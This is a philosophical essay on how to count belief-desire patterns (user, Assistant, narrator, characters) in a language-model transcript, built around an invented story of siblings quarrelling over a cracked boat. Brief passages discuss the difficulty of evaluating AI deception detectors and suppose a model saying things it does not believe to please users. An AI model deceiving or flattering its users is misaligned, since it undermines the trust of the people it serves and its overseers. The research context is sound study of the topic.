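# How many agents are in a transcript? Individuating and counting belief-desire patterns in language-model text

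## What is counted when we count belief-desire patterns in a transcript?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by calculating which words are likely to come next. Companies build chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and people use them to ask questions, write software and write fiction. A transcript is the whole text of one conversation, including the user's messages, the replies and any story inside the replies.

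In a transcript, the person typing and the AI that answers may both seem to have beliefs and desires. If the AI tells a story, its narrator and characters may seem to have them too. Philosophers have long argued over what it takes to have beliefs and desires, and some now ask whether language models, or the characters that models portray, qualify. How many believers a single transcript contains is a separate question, and there is no standard method for answering it.

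We will use an invented example throughout. A user asks an AI assistant for a scene in which a brother and sister argue over whether to sell a boat. At the start of the reply, a narrator describes the boatyard and reports what the two say. Ana wants to sell the boat and Ben wants to keep it. The narrator tells the reader that Ana knows the hull is cracked. She has not told Ben, who thinks it is sound. Partway through, the story stops and the Assistant asks the user how long the scene should be. The user answers, and the argument continues.

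### How the transcript comes about

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Given any sequence of n tokens, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until the reply ends. If the scene has reached the words "Ben ran his hand along the", then "rail" and "hull" might get high probabilities and "Tuesday" almost none. If the program draws "rail", the model next calculates probabilities for the token that follows "Ben ran his hand along the rail".

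The user's words go into the same sequence. Shanahan (2022) points out in *Talking About Large Language Models* that a bare model is not a conversational agent. It becomes part of one when software sets out the conversation like the script of a play, with a label before each speaker's part, and has the model continue from the AI's label. The user does not see the labels. When the user writes again, the software adds the new message and the model continues the longer script.

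Developers first train a model to predict how texts continue, using an enormous body of human writing that includes novels, screenplays and interviews. They don't build a separate component for each speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that to predict such writing accurately, the model must represent the people in it. Their example is a short story that an early form of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with only this first stage of training, helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been after the same job for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, they say, the model has to keep track of what Linda and David each believe and want, and of what the story's implicit author is trying to do. Similarly, plausible next lines in the boat scene depend on Ana knowing about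 the crack and Ben not knowing.

In a second stage, post-training, developers produce the Assistant by adjusting the model so that the text after the AI's label is more helpful and accurate and less harmful. Marks and colleagues use "the Assistant" for the character who speaks after that label, and they distinguish this character from both the model and the finished product. The Assistant is a chat model's default character, but not its only one. If a user asks for a story, the narrator, Ana and Ben all appear in text that follows the Assistant's label, which is a large part of why the counting is awkward.

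### Predicting things by their beliefs and desires

The idea of counting believers by what they do, without first looking inside them, comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three strategies, or "stances", for predicting what a thing will do.

An observer taking the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of nature. A cook takes this stance when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. An observer taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. An observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese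 at another, we can predict which way it will go because we assume it has noticed both, wants the cheese, and wants to avoid the cat.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, explains how the intentional stance works. The observer treats the thing as rational, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. His rule of thumb for beliefs is to attribute the relevant truths that the thing's experience has made available to it. False beliefs need a special explanation. In the boat scene, Ana has seen the crack and Ben has not, perhaps because he last looked at the hull when it was sound. Ben wants to keep the boat, so a reader can expect him to suggest taking it out at the weekend and Ana to find some reason against it.

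An engineer could instead work through the model's calculations to get the probability of every token in Ben's next line. That would be more exact, but with billions of parameters it would be hopeless to do by hand. The reader can predict the gist of the line with almost no effort.

Dennett calls something an intentional system if we can reliably predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This excludes the lectern in his example. We could say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and so predict that it will stay put. But we could already predict that without attributing any beliefs or desires to it.

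The intentional stance is a method of prediction, and a person can use it without holding any view about what beliefs are. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that ascribing beliefs and desires to a chess computer is the best way to anticipate its moves, and he set aside whether it "really" has them. By 1981 he held that being predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. Philosophers call this kind of view interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

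Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a person who buys a cup of coffee because she wants coffee and believes that buying one is the best way to get it. This explanation is less accurate than a full account in terms of cells or atoms, but it is far easier to use. It also applies well beyond the one purchase, since it predicts that she will probably not want more after several cups and may want coffee again tomorrow. They judge an explanation by its accuracy, its power (whether it makes predictions across a wide range of circumstances) and its tractability (whether those predictions are easy to derive). Explaining an apple's fall by its "desire" to fall is easy enough but has no power, because we can tell when the apple wants to fall only by seeing it fall.

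A count made on interpretationist terms will not persuade someone who thinks that belief requires a particular state of the brain. But interpretationism lets us ask a question about transcripts that evidence can help answer. Dennett insists that, although anyone can adopt the intentional stance towards anything, whether it succeeds is an objective matter.

A belief-desire pattern is a set of beliefs and desires that together predict a run of behaviour. The phrase is a working label, not an established term, although Dennett does write of patterns in behaviour that are visible only from the intentional stance. He later tied their reality to whether they allow a shorter description of the data. The unit of the count is the whole set. Dennett very much doubted that anyone could devise an agreed way to count individual beliefs, and it would be strange to ask how many beliefs Ana has about the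 boat. It seems easier to say whether her beliefs and Ben's belong in one set or two.

### Who might be in the boat transcript

There are six candidates.

| Candidate | What it seems to want | What it seems to believe |
|---|---|---|
| User | A scene of a suitable length | That the Assistant can write one |
| Assistant | To write what the user asked for | That the user has not yet given a length |
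| Narrator | To tell a reader about the quarrel | That the hull has a crack and Ben does not know |
| Ana | To sell the boat | That the hull has a crack |
| Ben | To keep the boat | That the hull is sound |
| The model itself | Nothing obvious | Nothing obvious, though it gives every possible next token a probability |

Every answer from one to six has something to recommend it.

The argument for counting only one agent is that only the user is a human being. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) discuss and reject a similar view, which they attribute to the philosopher Jonathan Birch. Birch holds that the lasting companion in a chat is an illusion that the user projects onto the conversation. If he is right, the user is the only believer who persists throughout the transcript.

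Someone who thinks of storytelling as pretence will naturally count two agents. Keeling and Street describe a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays Cadenza the Bard. An observer could predict the game equally well by positing four minds or only the players' two, but the players' minds also account for the moments when someone breaks character to argue about the rules. Keeling and Street conclude that there are good grounds to treat the characters' mental states as nested within the players'. The boat scene contains a similar moment, because the question about length makes sense coming from an Assistant that is writing a story but not from Ana or Ben. So perhaps the only agents are the user and the Assistant, and the Assistant imagines the siblings.

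That extends their argument and is not something they claim. Keeling and Street argue that characters such as the Assistant plausibly have minds, but they explicitly set aside fictional characters such as Frodo Baggins. Their case for the Assistant therefore does not settle whether Ana and Ben have minds.

A reader absorbed in the quarrel might count three agents: the user, Ana and Ben. On this reading, the Assistant is more like the alarm clock than the mouse. Its makers designed it to carry out instructions and to ask when one is incomplete, and the narrator is just the form its output takes. Keeling and Street accept that the design stance is sometimes enough. If a user merely tells a model to be a pirate, that instruction and the fact that the model predicts text may explain the pirate talk without any psychology.

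We get four if we add the Assistant back, on the grounds that one set of aims explains both its question and its use of the answer, and treat the narrator as the Assistant's storytelling voice. We get five if we count the narrator separately. The narrator addresses a reader, knows about the crack and shows no sign of knowing that a user exists, while the Assistant is concerned with the user and the length of the scene.

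The count reaches six if we add the model, which produced everything outside the user's turns. Some people suspect that the model is a single agent behind every voice. Shanahan and colleagues deny this, writing that the simulator (the model together with the program that draws the tokens) has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". Marks and colleagues are more cautious. They think it is sensible to discuss Linda's and David's beliefs and goals but may be fraught to discuss the model's, and they leave open whether there is some source of agency outside the Assistant.

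Two people can also agree on the number of agents but disagree about which ones they are. Someone who leaves out the human user and counts the Assistant, the narrator, Ana and Ben will also get four. Anyone reporting a count should therefore list the agents it includes.

### Other things one could count

Several other totals are easy to confuse with this one. The simplest is the number of names. The boat may have a name, the narrator has none, and Ben's sister is still one person if he calls her by a nickname.

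Counting models works no better, because one model can write both Ana's lines and Ben's. A chat service may also send different messages in one conversation to models of different sizes. Keeling and Street argue that a character can survive such a switch if the new model can continue with the same dispositions.

Running copies raise the same problem more sharply. Birch observes that ten exchanges in one conversation might involve ten copies of a model in ten data centres. An engineer allocating hardware would be right to count ten. But when the Assistant asks about length in one turn and uses the answer in the next, a single set of beliefs and desires predicts both turns, so ten describes the Assistant poorly. Keeling and Street compare the Assistant to the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*, a role that a series of men take on.

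The count covers only the text that the model and the user actually produced, so it excludes characters that the model could have produced but did not. Keeling and Street similarly call characters that remain latent in a model merely potential minds. Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to show how a model could have produced something different. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions and then asks what the object was. If the user has the chatbot generate its final answer again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier replies equally well. Unless the chatbot recorded an object, perhaps in hidden notes, it never had one in mind. Similarly, if the model generates Ana's scene again, she may want to keep the boat.

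Finally, we can count belief-desire patterns without deciding whether any of them belongs to a conscious subject. Dennett took the intentional stance towards chess computers regardless of whether they were conscious. Lederman and Mahowald stress that interpretationism requires neither consciousness nor sentience, and Keeling and Street, who defend the minds of characters at length, remain neutral on whether those characters experience anything. Someone who finds five belief-desire patterns in the boat transcript has not taken a position on whether anyone but the user feels anything. Ana may want to hide the crack from Ben, and that desire may predict what she says next, whether or not she is conscious.

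## When does a character's belief-desire pattern really exist?

Ana, Ben and the narrator are only candidates. Before we count any of them, we need a way to tell whether a belief-desire pattern is in the text or only imagined by the reader. People attribute moods to their cars, and they are even more tempted to attribute beliefs and desires to a fluent chatbot.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) proposes a test that does not depend on whether anyone notices the pattern. He is answering philosophers who thought that beliefs must either exist as plainly as viruses do or not exist at all. He compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, but it is very useful in calculations. He contrasts it with the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost, which is just as well defined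 but useless. He thinks that if we want to call centres of gravity real and ignore the sock point, it is because centres of gravity help us describe how things behave.

### Noisy bars and gliders

To make "help us to describe" precise, Dennett uses six pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The same program printed all six. It prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, so that five black squares appear side by side. It also spoils some of the dots at random. In the cleanest picture the squares are almost perfect. In the noisiest, nobody could tell that the program was printing squares.

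Suppose we want to send one of these pictures to someone. We can always list the color of each dot in turn, which Dennett calls the bit map. This takes 900 bits, one per dot, for any picture, even one with no pattern. For the cleanest picture, a shorter message can give the rule for the squares and then list a few exceptions. Noisier pictures need longer lists of exceptions, and for the noisiest, the message is no shorter than the bit map. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone ever comes up with that description.

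We can't compress the pictures just by naming them A to F and sending a single letter, because, as Dennett points out, the names have to belong to a general system. A system with a separate name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names as long as the bit map. Similarly, a transcript reader who waits for each of Ana's lines and then invents a belief to fit it has only renamed what she said.

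We often don't need an exact copy. We may be content to know that a picture shows the bars with 25% noise, without knowing which dots are wrong, or we may ignore the noise altogether. Dennett argues that when we predict people from their beliefs and desires, we also accept some mistakes in return for a description simple enough to use. He points out that someone who bets on the next dot by assuming that the bars will continue, and who allows for the noise when setting the odds, will make money. Astrologers have elaborate patterns too, but he remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on them, only by selling them. So Ben can still have a pattern if he occasionally says something out of character.

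Dennett's other main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It consists of a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At each step, a cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on. Otherwise, it will be off. These are the only rules, so anyone who can see the grid can calculate any future state exactly.

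A glider is a group of five "on" cells that regains its shape after four ticks, one cell further along the diagonal. The cells themselves can't move. But someone who knows about gliders can predict, without applying the rule 400 times, that after 400 ticks this one will be 100 cells further along if nothing gets in its way. Dennett also imagines an enormous arrangement of gliders and other shapes that works as a computer and plays chess. Predicting its behaviour from the rule would mean tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. An observer who realised that it was a chess computer could instead predict its next move by looking for a good one.

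The chess player is worth knowing about even though the exact rule is available all along. In much the same way, Ana would still be worth knowing about for an engineer who could calculate the probability of every word in the boat scene.

### Birch, Wilson and the pirate

Keeling and Street apply this criterion to the characters that models portray in conversation. Their view, which they call realism, holds that characters exist, have beliefs and desires, and persist through a conversation. Their main opponent is Birch, whose view they call illusionism.

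Birch, as Keeling and Street report his argument, denies that a conversation with a language model involves a lasting companion, though he allows that the model might have momentary mental states while it calculates. He argues that successive replies may come from different copies of the model in different data centres, and that even within one copy, separately trained sub-networks may handle different queries. Only the written record lasts for the whole conversation. He likens the impression of a companion to what people experience watching a well-known animation in which plain triangles seem to have goals.

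He thinks psychological continuity is missing. It consists of the causal links by which an experience leads to a later memory, or an intention to a later act. Keeling and Street follow the philosopher Derek Parfit in allowing these links to form overlapping chains, so an adult can be continuous with a child whose days she no longer remembers.

They accuse Birch of a category error because he looks for the character inside whatever machine is producing it at the moment, whereas they locate it in the conversation. Suppose a user tells the Assistant off for being condescending, and much later the Assistant is condescending again and apologises profusely. The reprimand helps explain the apology, which is the kind of link continuity requires. That link holds wherever the computers are, provided the model writing the apology can still continue the same character.

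This seems right, since someone trying to predict the apology would learn nothing useful from the location of the data centre. But it shows only that distributed processing does not rule out a pattern. Keeling and Street still have to show that there is one, which they try to do with the example of a volleyball.

In the film *Cast Away* (2000), a castaway named Chuck befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. The ball moves only when something pushes it, and Chuck's theories about Wilson's state of mind don't help predict when that will happen. Keeling and Street imagine that Chuck's brother joins him on the island and that the two must independently predict Wilson's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to him. We have no reason to expect them to agree, since nothing the ball does could correct either of them. By contrast, two users predicting whether a chatbot's character will refuse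 a request can both check their predictions against its answer. If they made the same wrong guess, they would revise it in the same direction.

This argument has a gap, because observers' agreement shows that there is a pattern, but the pattern need not be one of beliefs and desires. Two observers can also agree about when an alarm clock will ring. The pirate that Keeling and Street mention is another example. Observers who had seen the instruction "You are a pirate" could agree on the sort of talk that would follow, and attributing a desire for treasure would not improve their predictions.

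Keeling and Street do not say how detailed a character must be before attributing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict what it will say. It would help with a pirate who has hidden a map from his first mate and, forty messages later, changes the subject whenever the mate mentions a certain island. We would not expect him to do that just from the instruction to play a pirate.

The pirate example also shows why psychological descriptions need to be compared with the right alternatives. Keeling and Street mostly compare them with calculations about hardware and with the bare fact that models predict text, and it is hard to see how psychology could do worse than either in practice. The bit map is even easier to improve on, because English is so repetitive that a file-compression program can shorten almost any long text without any notion of a character. The serious alternatives are short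 summaries, such as the user's instruction, the genre of the story or a character's habit of speech. Keeling and Street do require that a character's mental states belong to the best compressed description of the conversation, which is strict enough if we take it seriously. Loosely paraphrased, their requirement is that a candidate qualifies only if attributing beliefs and desires to it improves predictions of its behaviour, compared with the best description without them, by enough to justify the added complexity.

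Keeling and Street argue only for plausibility, and extending their argument to fictional characters such as Ana and Ben is a further step. The point about correction still seems to apply to them. A reader who expects Ben to suggest a trip will find out in the next few lines whether he does, and a second reader can check the same lines.

A harder question, which arises only once there is a pattern, is whose pattern it is. Even Wilson has a sort of pattern, because if Schmuck listened to Chuck for a few weeks, he could probably guess what advice Chuck would next report from the ball. But Schmuck would be predicting Chuck, not Wilson. Similarly, Ana's lines might be best explained by the aims of whoever is telling the story, as with the players and their characters in the Dungeons & Dragons game.

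### Is the behaviour stable enough?

Another objection is that models are too erratic to have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard this as potentially the most serious objection. A slight change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by various means. They are impressed by AI agents that plan and carry out long programming tasks, but they note that such agents get their goals from a user's prompt and start each session afresh.

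Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies without committing to either. Perhaps each session produces a new agent. If someone asks a chatbot for poetry one day and a game of chess the next, there may be two agents, and the second wants to win at chess but has no interest in poetry. Or perhaps all this behaviour serves one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and the model sometimes says things it does not believe. They think the question is still open and call for experiments on how stable a model's plans are when the prompt changes.

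For counting within one transcript, it is enough to treat each session as having a new agent. If the user regenerates the scene and Ana now wants to keep the boat, that doesn't undermine the original Ana, just as an alternative ending doesn't undermine the heroine of a novel. It would be more damaging if, within a page, she demanded a sale, begged to keep the boat and demanded a sale again, with nothing in the story to explain why. Explaining everything she does by a goal of pleasing the user wouldn't solve this, because the pattern would then belong to something behind Ana rather than to her.

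Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) encountered this problem in practice, as they describe in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Testing a deception detector requires examples in which a model is definitely deceiving someone, and researchers have to know what the model believes to label those examples. They adopt the intentional stance, but judge that a model's beliefs depend far more on context than a person's or an animal's. If a researcher changes the scenario to see how the model responds, the model's beliefs may change or it may start playing a part, and either can look much like lying.

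A model's goals are also hard to identify. We can usually guess that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. With a model, we are unsure about both the goals and the beliefs. What a chatbot does also differs little from what it says, so researchers can't easily find cases where its actions contradict its words. Smith and colleagues think that models that take actions, such as writing and running software, may be easier to interpret.

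These difficulties are smaller for Ana than for the model that writes her. We know from the story what she wants, and she can act as well as speak. If the narrator reports that she pulls a tarpaulin over the cracked part of the hull while telling Ben that the boat is fine, a reader can compare what she does with what she says. The model wrote both, so this is evidence about Ana only if the story is coherent, and it doesn't show what the model believes, if it believes anything.

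Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, has a different reservation, about contact with the world. He accepts people saying that ChatGPT "thinks" someone wrote a certain paper, because this helps them make sense of what it says next. But he objects to using "belief" in its full sense for a simple chatbot, because it can't go and find things out, whereas a person asked whether a pot is full of water can walk over and look. He thinks less caution is needed as developers give chatbots access to images, web pages and eventually robot bodies.

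Ben can look inside his boat only in the sense that the narrator can say he does. But if the narrator says he lifts the floorboards and sees the crack, we can check whether he behaves differently afterwards. He should stop proposing trips, and he may well be angry with his sister. His beliefs should depend on context to this extent, since a belief that no discovery could change would be a poor guide to what he does next. Shanahan would presumably still not count this as belief in the full sense.

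### Does there have to be something inside?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought successful prediction was not enough to show that beliefs are real. As Dennett describes Fodor's view, beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain, rather like sentences in an internal code. Philosophers call this kind of view representationalism. A representationalist would not accept that Ana's beliefs are real on the evidence of her dialogue alone.

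Dennett answers with another set of pictures. His program scattered black dots most thickly around five centres, then picked narrow slits at random and gave all the dots in each slit the colour of the majority. Fairly sharp bars emerged, although the program contained no instruction to draw an edge. Close inspection can distinguish these pictures from the earlier ones, which he made by printing bars and adding noise, but he argues it can be reasonable to ignore the difference and call them all bars. Similarly, orderly behaviour may result from many small processes, none of which looks like a belief. Smith and colleagues agree that an explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief but is not required.

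There is some evidence that models have the internal representations that representationalists require. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on nothing but lists of moves in the board game Othello. Using only the model's internal activity, a separate program could classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The model had apparently formed a representation of the board, which nobody had described to it. Goldstein and Levinstein suspect that representationalists will find it easier than interpretationists to settle whether models have beliefs, because researchers can examine everything that goes on inside a model.

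A representation of a board is very different from separate records of what Ana and Ben each believe. Keeling and Street cite research by Sofroniew and colleagues, who found internal representations of emotions in a model. These representations matched the emotion relevant at that point in the text, but did not by themselves track how any one person felt over time. The model might do that by looking back at earlier parts of the text. If beliefs work the same way, a representationalist looking for a lasting record of Ana's beliefs may not find one, even if her behaviour is consistent throughout.

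### Quasi-beliefs

We can count belief-desire patterns without settling this dispute. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" to set it aside. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the corresponding belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. An interpretationist would say that this is all beliefs and desires are, but Chalmers leaves that open. Someone who thinks that only creatures with brains have beliefs can therefore agree that Ana quasi-believes the hull is cracked.

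A character whose behaviour is too erratic to interpret would lack quasi-beliefs as well as beliefs. Chalmers thinks that current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs. He also argues that the quasi-agents we talk to are tied to particular conversation threads, which suits counting agents one transcript at a time.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has a quasi-belief or an actual one. That may be right, but the number of patterns does not depend on their answer. Suppose someone finds four patterns in a transcript, one of them the human user's, and philosophers then conclude that only humans have genuine beliefs. There are still four patterns, one belonging to a believer and three to quasi-believers.

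### Ana, Ben and a passer-by

Suppose the boat scene is two pages long. On the second page, Ben proposes a sail on Saturday, and Ana remembers that she has to work. He offers to pull up the floorboards and look at the pump, and she tells him it is getting dark. Then he says he will agree to sell if she can find a buyer by Friday, and she accepts at once.

From the user's request for a quarrel, we would expect one of the two to argue for selling, but not to avoid a sail or worry about the light. If we suppose instead that Ana contradicts whatever Ben says, we can explain the sail and the floorboards, but we get the last exchange wrong. All three exchanges make sense if she wants to sell, knows that the hull is cracked, and thinks Ben would insist on mending it if he knew. The narrator mentioned the crack before any of this happened, so a reader could have predicted much of it. We could also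 guess fairly well what Ana would do if a friend of Ben's who repairs hulls walked into the yard, so she passes the test comfortably.

Ben is closer to the pirate. On the first page he mostly argues for keeping the boat, which the request predicts well enough once we know which side he is on. His belief that the hull is sound begins to matter when he proposes the sail, because a man who loved the boat and knew about the crack would look for someone to mend it. The belief would matter much more if he found the crack. If he then dropped the idea of a sail and asked Ana how long she had known, a very short description of his beliefs and desires would have predicted a good deal. If he kept praising the hull, we might doubt that there was ever more to him than a habit of speaking up for the boat. Ben probably passes on the two pages we have, but a reader who had seen only the first would have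 been right to withhold judgment.

Near the end of the transcript, a man walking a dog stops at the gate, says "Lovely boat, that," and goes on his way. He may be fond of boats, want to be friendly, or hope to buy this one cheaply. Each of these explanations fits his line, but none predicts anything else in the transcript, because he does nothing else. Quoting him takes fewer words than explaining him. He therefore doesn't count as an agent, although a real man who said the same thing would, because his beliefs and desires would help us predict the rest of his day. The character might count if he came back on a third page, asked what they wanted for the boat and shook his head at the state of the hull.

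## When are there two patterns and not one?

Beliefs and desires help us predict both Ana and Ben on the two pages we have, but that doesn't mean each of them needs a separate set of beliefs and desires. One reader could put everything the siblings believe and want into a single set and call it the family's. Another could give Ana two sets, one for when she talks about money and one for when she talks about the weather.

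Two criteria, predictive separability and goal consistency, help us choose between such readings. They and the accompanying test with a secret draw on philosophers' work on divided minds, but their wording is new and none of the three is an established standard.

### Predicting Ana without Ben

Two candidates are predictively separable if we predict each one's behaviour best from its own beliefs and desires, and gain little by adding the other's.

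To check this for Ana, we cover up each of her lines in turn and ask a reader to guess the gist of it. The reader has a list of what Ana believes and wants, based on earlier parts of the story, and a record of everything that both siblings have heard or seen so far. A second reader has the same material plus a list of what Ben believes and wants. If H is the shared record, A is Ana's list and B is Ben's, then

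gain from adding Ben = E(Ana | H, A) − E(Ana | H, A, B)

where E is the share of Ana's lines that a reader gets wrong. Suppose she has twenty lines, and the first reader gets six wrong and the second gets five. The gain is 30% − 25%, or five percentage points. That is a single line, which could easily be luck. Suppose a third reader, who has the record and only Ben's list, gets fourteen wrong. Then Ana's own list matters a great deal and Ben's hardly matters. If Ben's lines give similar results, the two are separable.

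Both readers need the shared record because Ana and Ben are talking to each other. Ben loves sailing, so he proposes a sail on Saturday, and Ana replies that she has to work. If the first reader had not seen the proposal, Ben's love of sailing would seem highly informative about Ana's excuse. But it affects her only through what he says, which is how one person's desires ordinarily affect another, so once the proposal is in the record, his love of sailing gives no further information about her excuse.

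Ana's opinions about Ben belong on her own list of beliefs and desires. She thinks he would insist on mending the hull, and that belief would guide her even if it were false. Suppose Ben has secretly seen the crack and decided to keep quiet. A reader who knows this should predict Ana no better than a reader who doesn't, because Ana doesn't know it. If knowing it does improve the prediction, either her list is incomplete or the model has used Ben's knowledge in writing her lines, which causes separate problems for counting.

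A small gain is not enough to count two patterns without the third reader's result. If Ana's and Ben's lists were identical, adding his would gain nothing, but we would have no reason to keep two lists. There is also no natural cut-off for a "little" gain, because it depends on how heavily we penalise an extra set of beliefs and desires.

### Telling one of them a secret

In a finished text, Ana and Ben may never face a situation in which their beliefs would lead them to act differently, but someone with access to the model can create one.

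Suppose Ben goes to the shed for a rope. We make two copies of the transcript up to that point. In one copy, Ana's broker phones to tell her that the only buyer has pulled out. In the other, her dentist's receptionist phones with a reminder, so that we can see the effect of an interruption by itself. We then have the model continue each copy many times, because even continuations of the same copy will differ somewhat.

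If Ana and Ben are separate, the broker's news should change Ana's lines straight away. Ben should come back with the rope and carry on as before, until she tells him or he notices that something is wrong. If he walks out of the shed already consoling her about the lost sale, the model is not keeping their beliefs separate. We would then repeat the test with something only Ben knows.

The copies don't add to the count, but they are evidence about Ana in the original because they begin with everything she has already said and done. A reader who has only a printout must rely on secrets that the story happens to contain, such as the crack in the hull. Ana saw the crack and Ben did not, and on the second page Ana is the one who avoids the pump.

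### One set of desires

A candidate meets the criterion of goal consistency if one stable set of desires, with beliefs that change for intelligible reasons, fits all the behaviour we have assigned to it. We can use this criterion to catch the opposite mistake of putting two agents under one name. Ana meets it so far. She would still meet it if a surveyor told her that the crack was only in the paint and she then agreed to go sailing, because she would have learned that sailing was safe.

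An agent can be consistent in this sense and still want things that it can't have together. Davidson (1982), in *Paradoxes of Irrationality*, gives the example of someone who has made two promises that require being in Addis Ababa and Bora Bora on the same date. This person has good reasons to be in each place, and nobody would conclude that there are two people. Similarly, Ana may be fond of the boat and still want to sell it, provided we can say which desire is usually stronger. We would have trouble treating her as one agent if the stronger desire changed from line to line for no reason.

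This criterion is easy to cheat. "Ana wants to sell the boat on odd-numbered pages and keep it on even-numbered ones" describes a single set of desires, in a way, and with enough clauses like that we could fit any transcript. So the desires have to help us predict lines that we did not use to work them out.

### Four ways to pair beliefs and desires

Two characters can have the same goal but different information. Suppose both siblings want to sell the boat for as much as possible, but only Ana knows about the crack. Ben suggests bringing in a surveyor to prove what the boat is worth, and Ana finds a reason to wait. The same desire explains what they both do, but no single set of beliefs does, so we need two patterns. If Ana then tells Ben about the crack, their beliefs and desires may match for a page or so. It would be odd to say that one of the two patterns had vanished, and another private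 phone call would make their beliefs differ again.

*The same information with opposed goals.* Suppose both know about the crack, but Ana wants to sell the boat and Ben wants to keep it. The yard manager tells them together that he is doubling the mooring fees. Ana says that settles it, while Ben says he knows of a cheaper mooring up the river. A single agent with mixed feelings about the boat would probably waver at this news, but neither Ana nor Ben does. There are two patterns here, even though neither is keeping a secret from the other.

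Two named characters in a transcript can have identical beliefs and desires. Pip and Col, for example, are deckhands who want to get home before it rains. They know the same things and finish each other's sentences. Philosophers distinguish a type from its tokens. In an example from Lederman and Mahowald, someone who writes "Shakespeare" on a blackboard five times has written five tokens of one word. Pip and Col could be two tokens of one type of agent, or a single pattern with two names.

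Col and Pip are not yet predictively separable, because Col's list of beliefs and desires predicts Pip exactly as well as Pip's own list does. But real twins who agreed about everything would still be two people, since something could happen to one and not the other. To test whether this is true of Col and Pip, we continue the story by sending Pip alone to the office, where he hears that the yard is closing early. If he starts packing up and Col has no idea why, they were two patterns that happened to match. If Col is just as likely as Pip to mention the early closing, they are more like one pattern with two speakers. When we can't run this test and the story never separates them, it seems safer to count one pattern, even though the story has two deckhands, because a second list would predict nothing new.

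One name can have two sets of goals attached to it. The siblings know a Mr Doyle only from notes that someone pins to the boat. Some notes press them to leave because another customer needs the berth. Others offer them a discount to stay all winter and don't mention any customer. A single scheme might explain both, for example if Doyle wants to raise the rent and is keeping the siblings off balance. But suppose the pressing notes are always in pencil and the friendly ones always in ink, each kind fits its own steady aim, and the writer in ink never shows any sign of knowing what the siblings replied to the pencil notes. It would then be reasonable to think that two clerks are signing Doyle's name. If all the pressing notes came before Easter and all the friendly ones after it, Doyle might simply have changed his mind. A name whose goals change over time needs separate treatment.

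### Why a contradiction is not enough

Individual people often contradict themselves, so we can't simply count a new agent whenever we find a contradiction.

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis says he once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He allowed a margin of 20 degrees for each belief, so the first two put the street and the railroad at least 50 degrees apart, which contradicts the third. He held each belief, but he says he never believed all three at once. His beliefs came in overlapping fragments, and different fragments guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railroad, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. When the fragments came together, he changed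 his mind and decided that both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

Nobody would say that Lewis was two people when he walked around Princeton. The fragments of his beliefs shared most of their contents and presumably served the same desire to get to places. He could also correct the mistake just by bringing his beliefs together, without having to win an argument with anyone.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, show how to describe such people exactly with an "access table", which lists the kinds of situation in which someone has to choose or answer and the information available to that person in each. In one of their examples, Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, who lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H, but when someone asks for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't produce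 it. A plain list of Jack's beliefs gets one of these answers wrong whether or not it includes the fact that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H.

Their case of a witness to a crime involves an outright contradiction. At police lineups, she confidently picks out men with thin, bearded faces. With a sketch artist, she just as confidently produces a fat, beardless face. We can't call her uncertain, because an uncertain person would hesitate. Calling her confused isn't enough, because that would equally describe a second witness who picked beardless men and sketched bearded ones. An access table has one row for lineups and one for sketches, so it describes both witnesses correctly.

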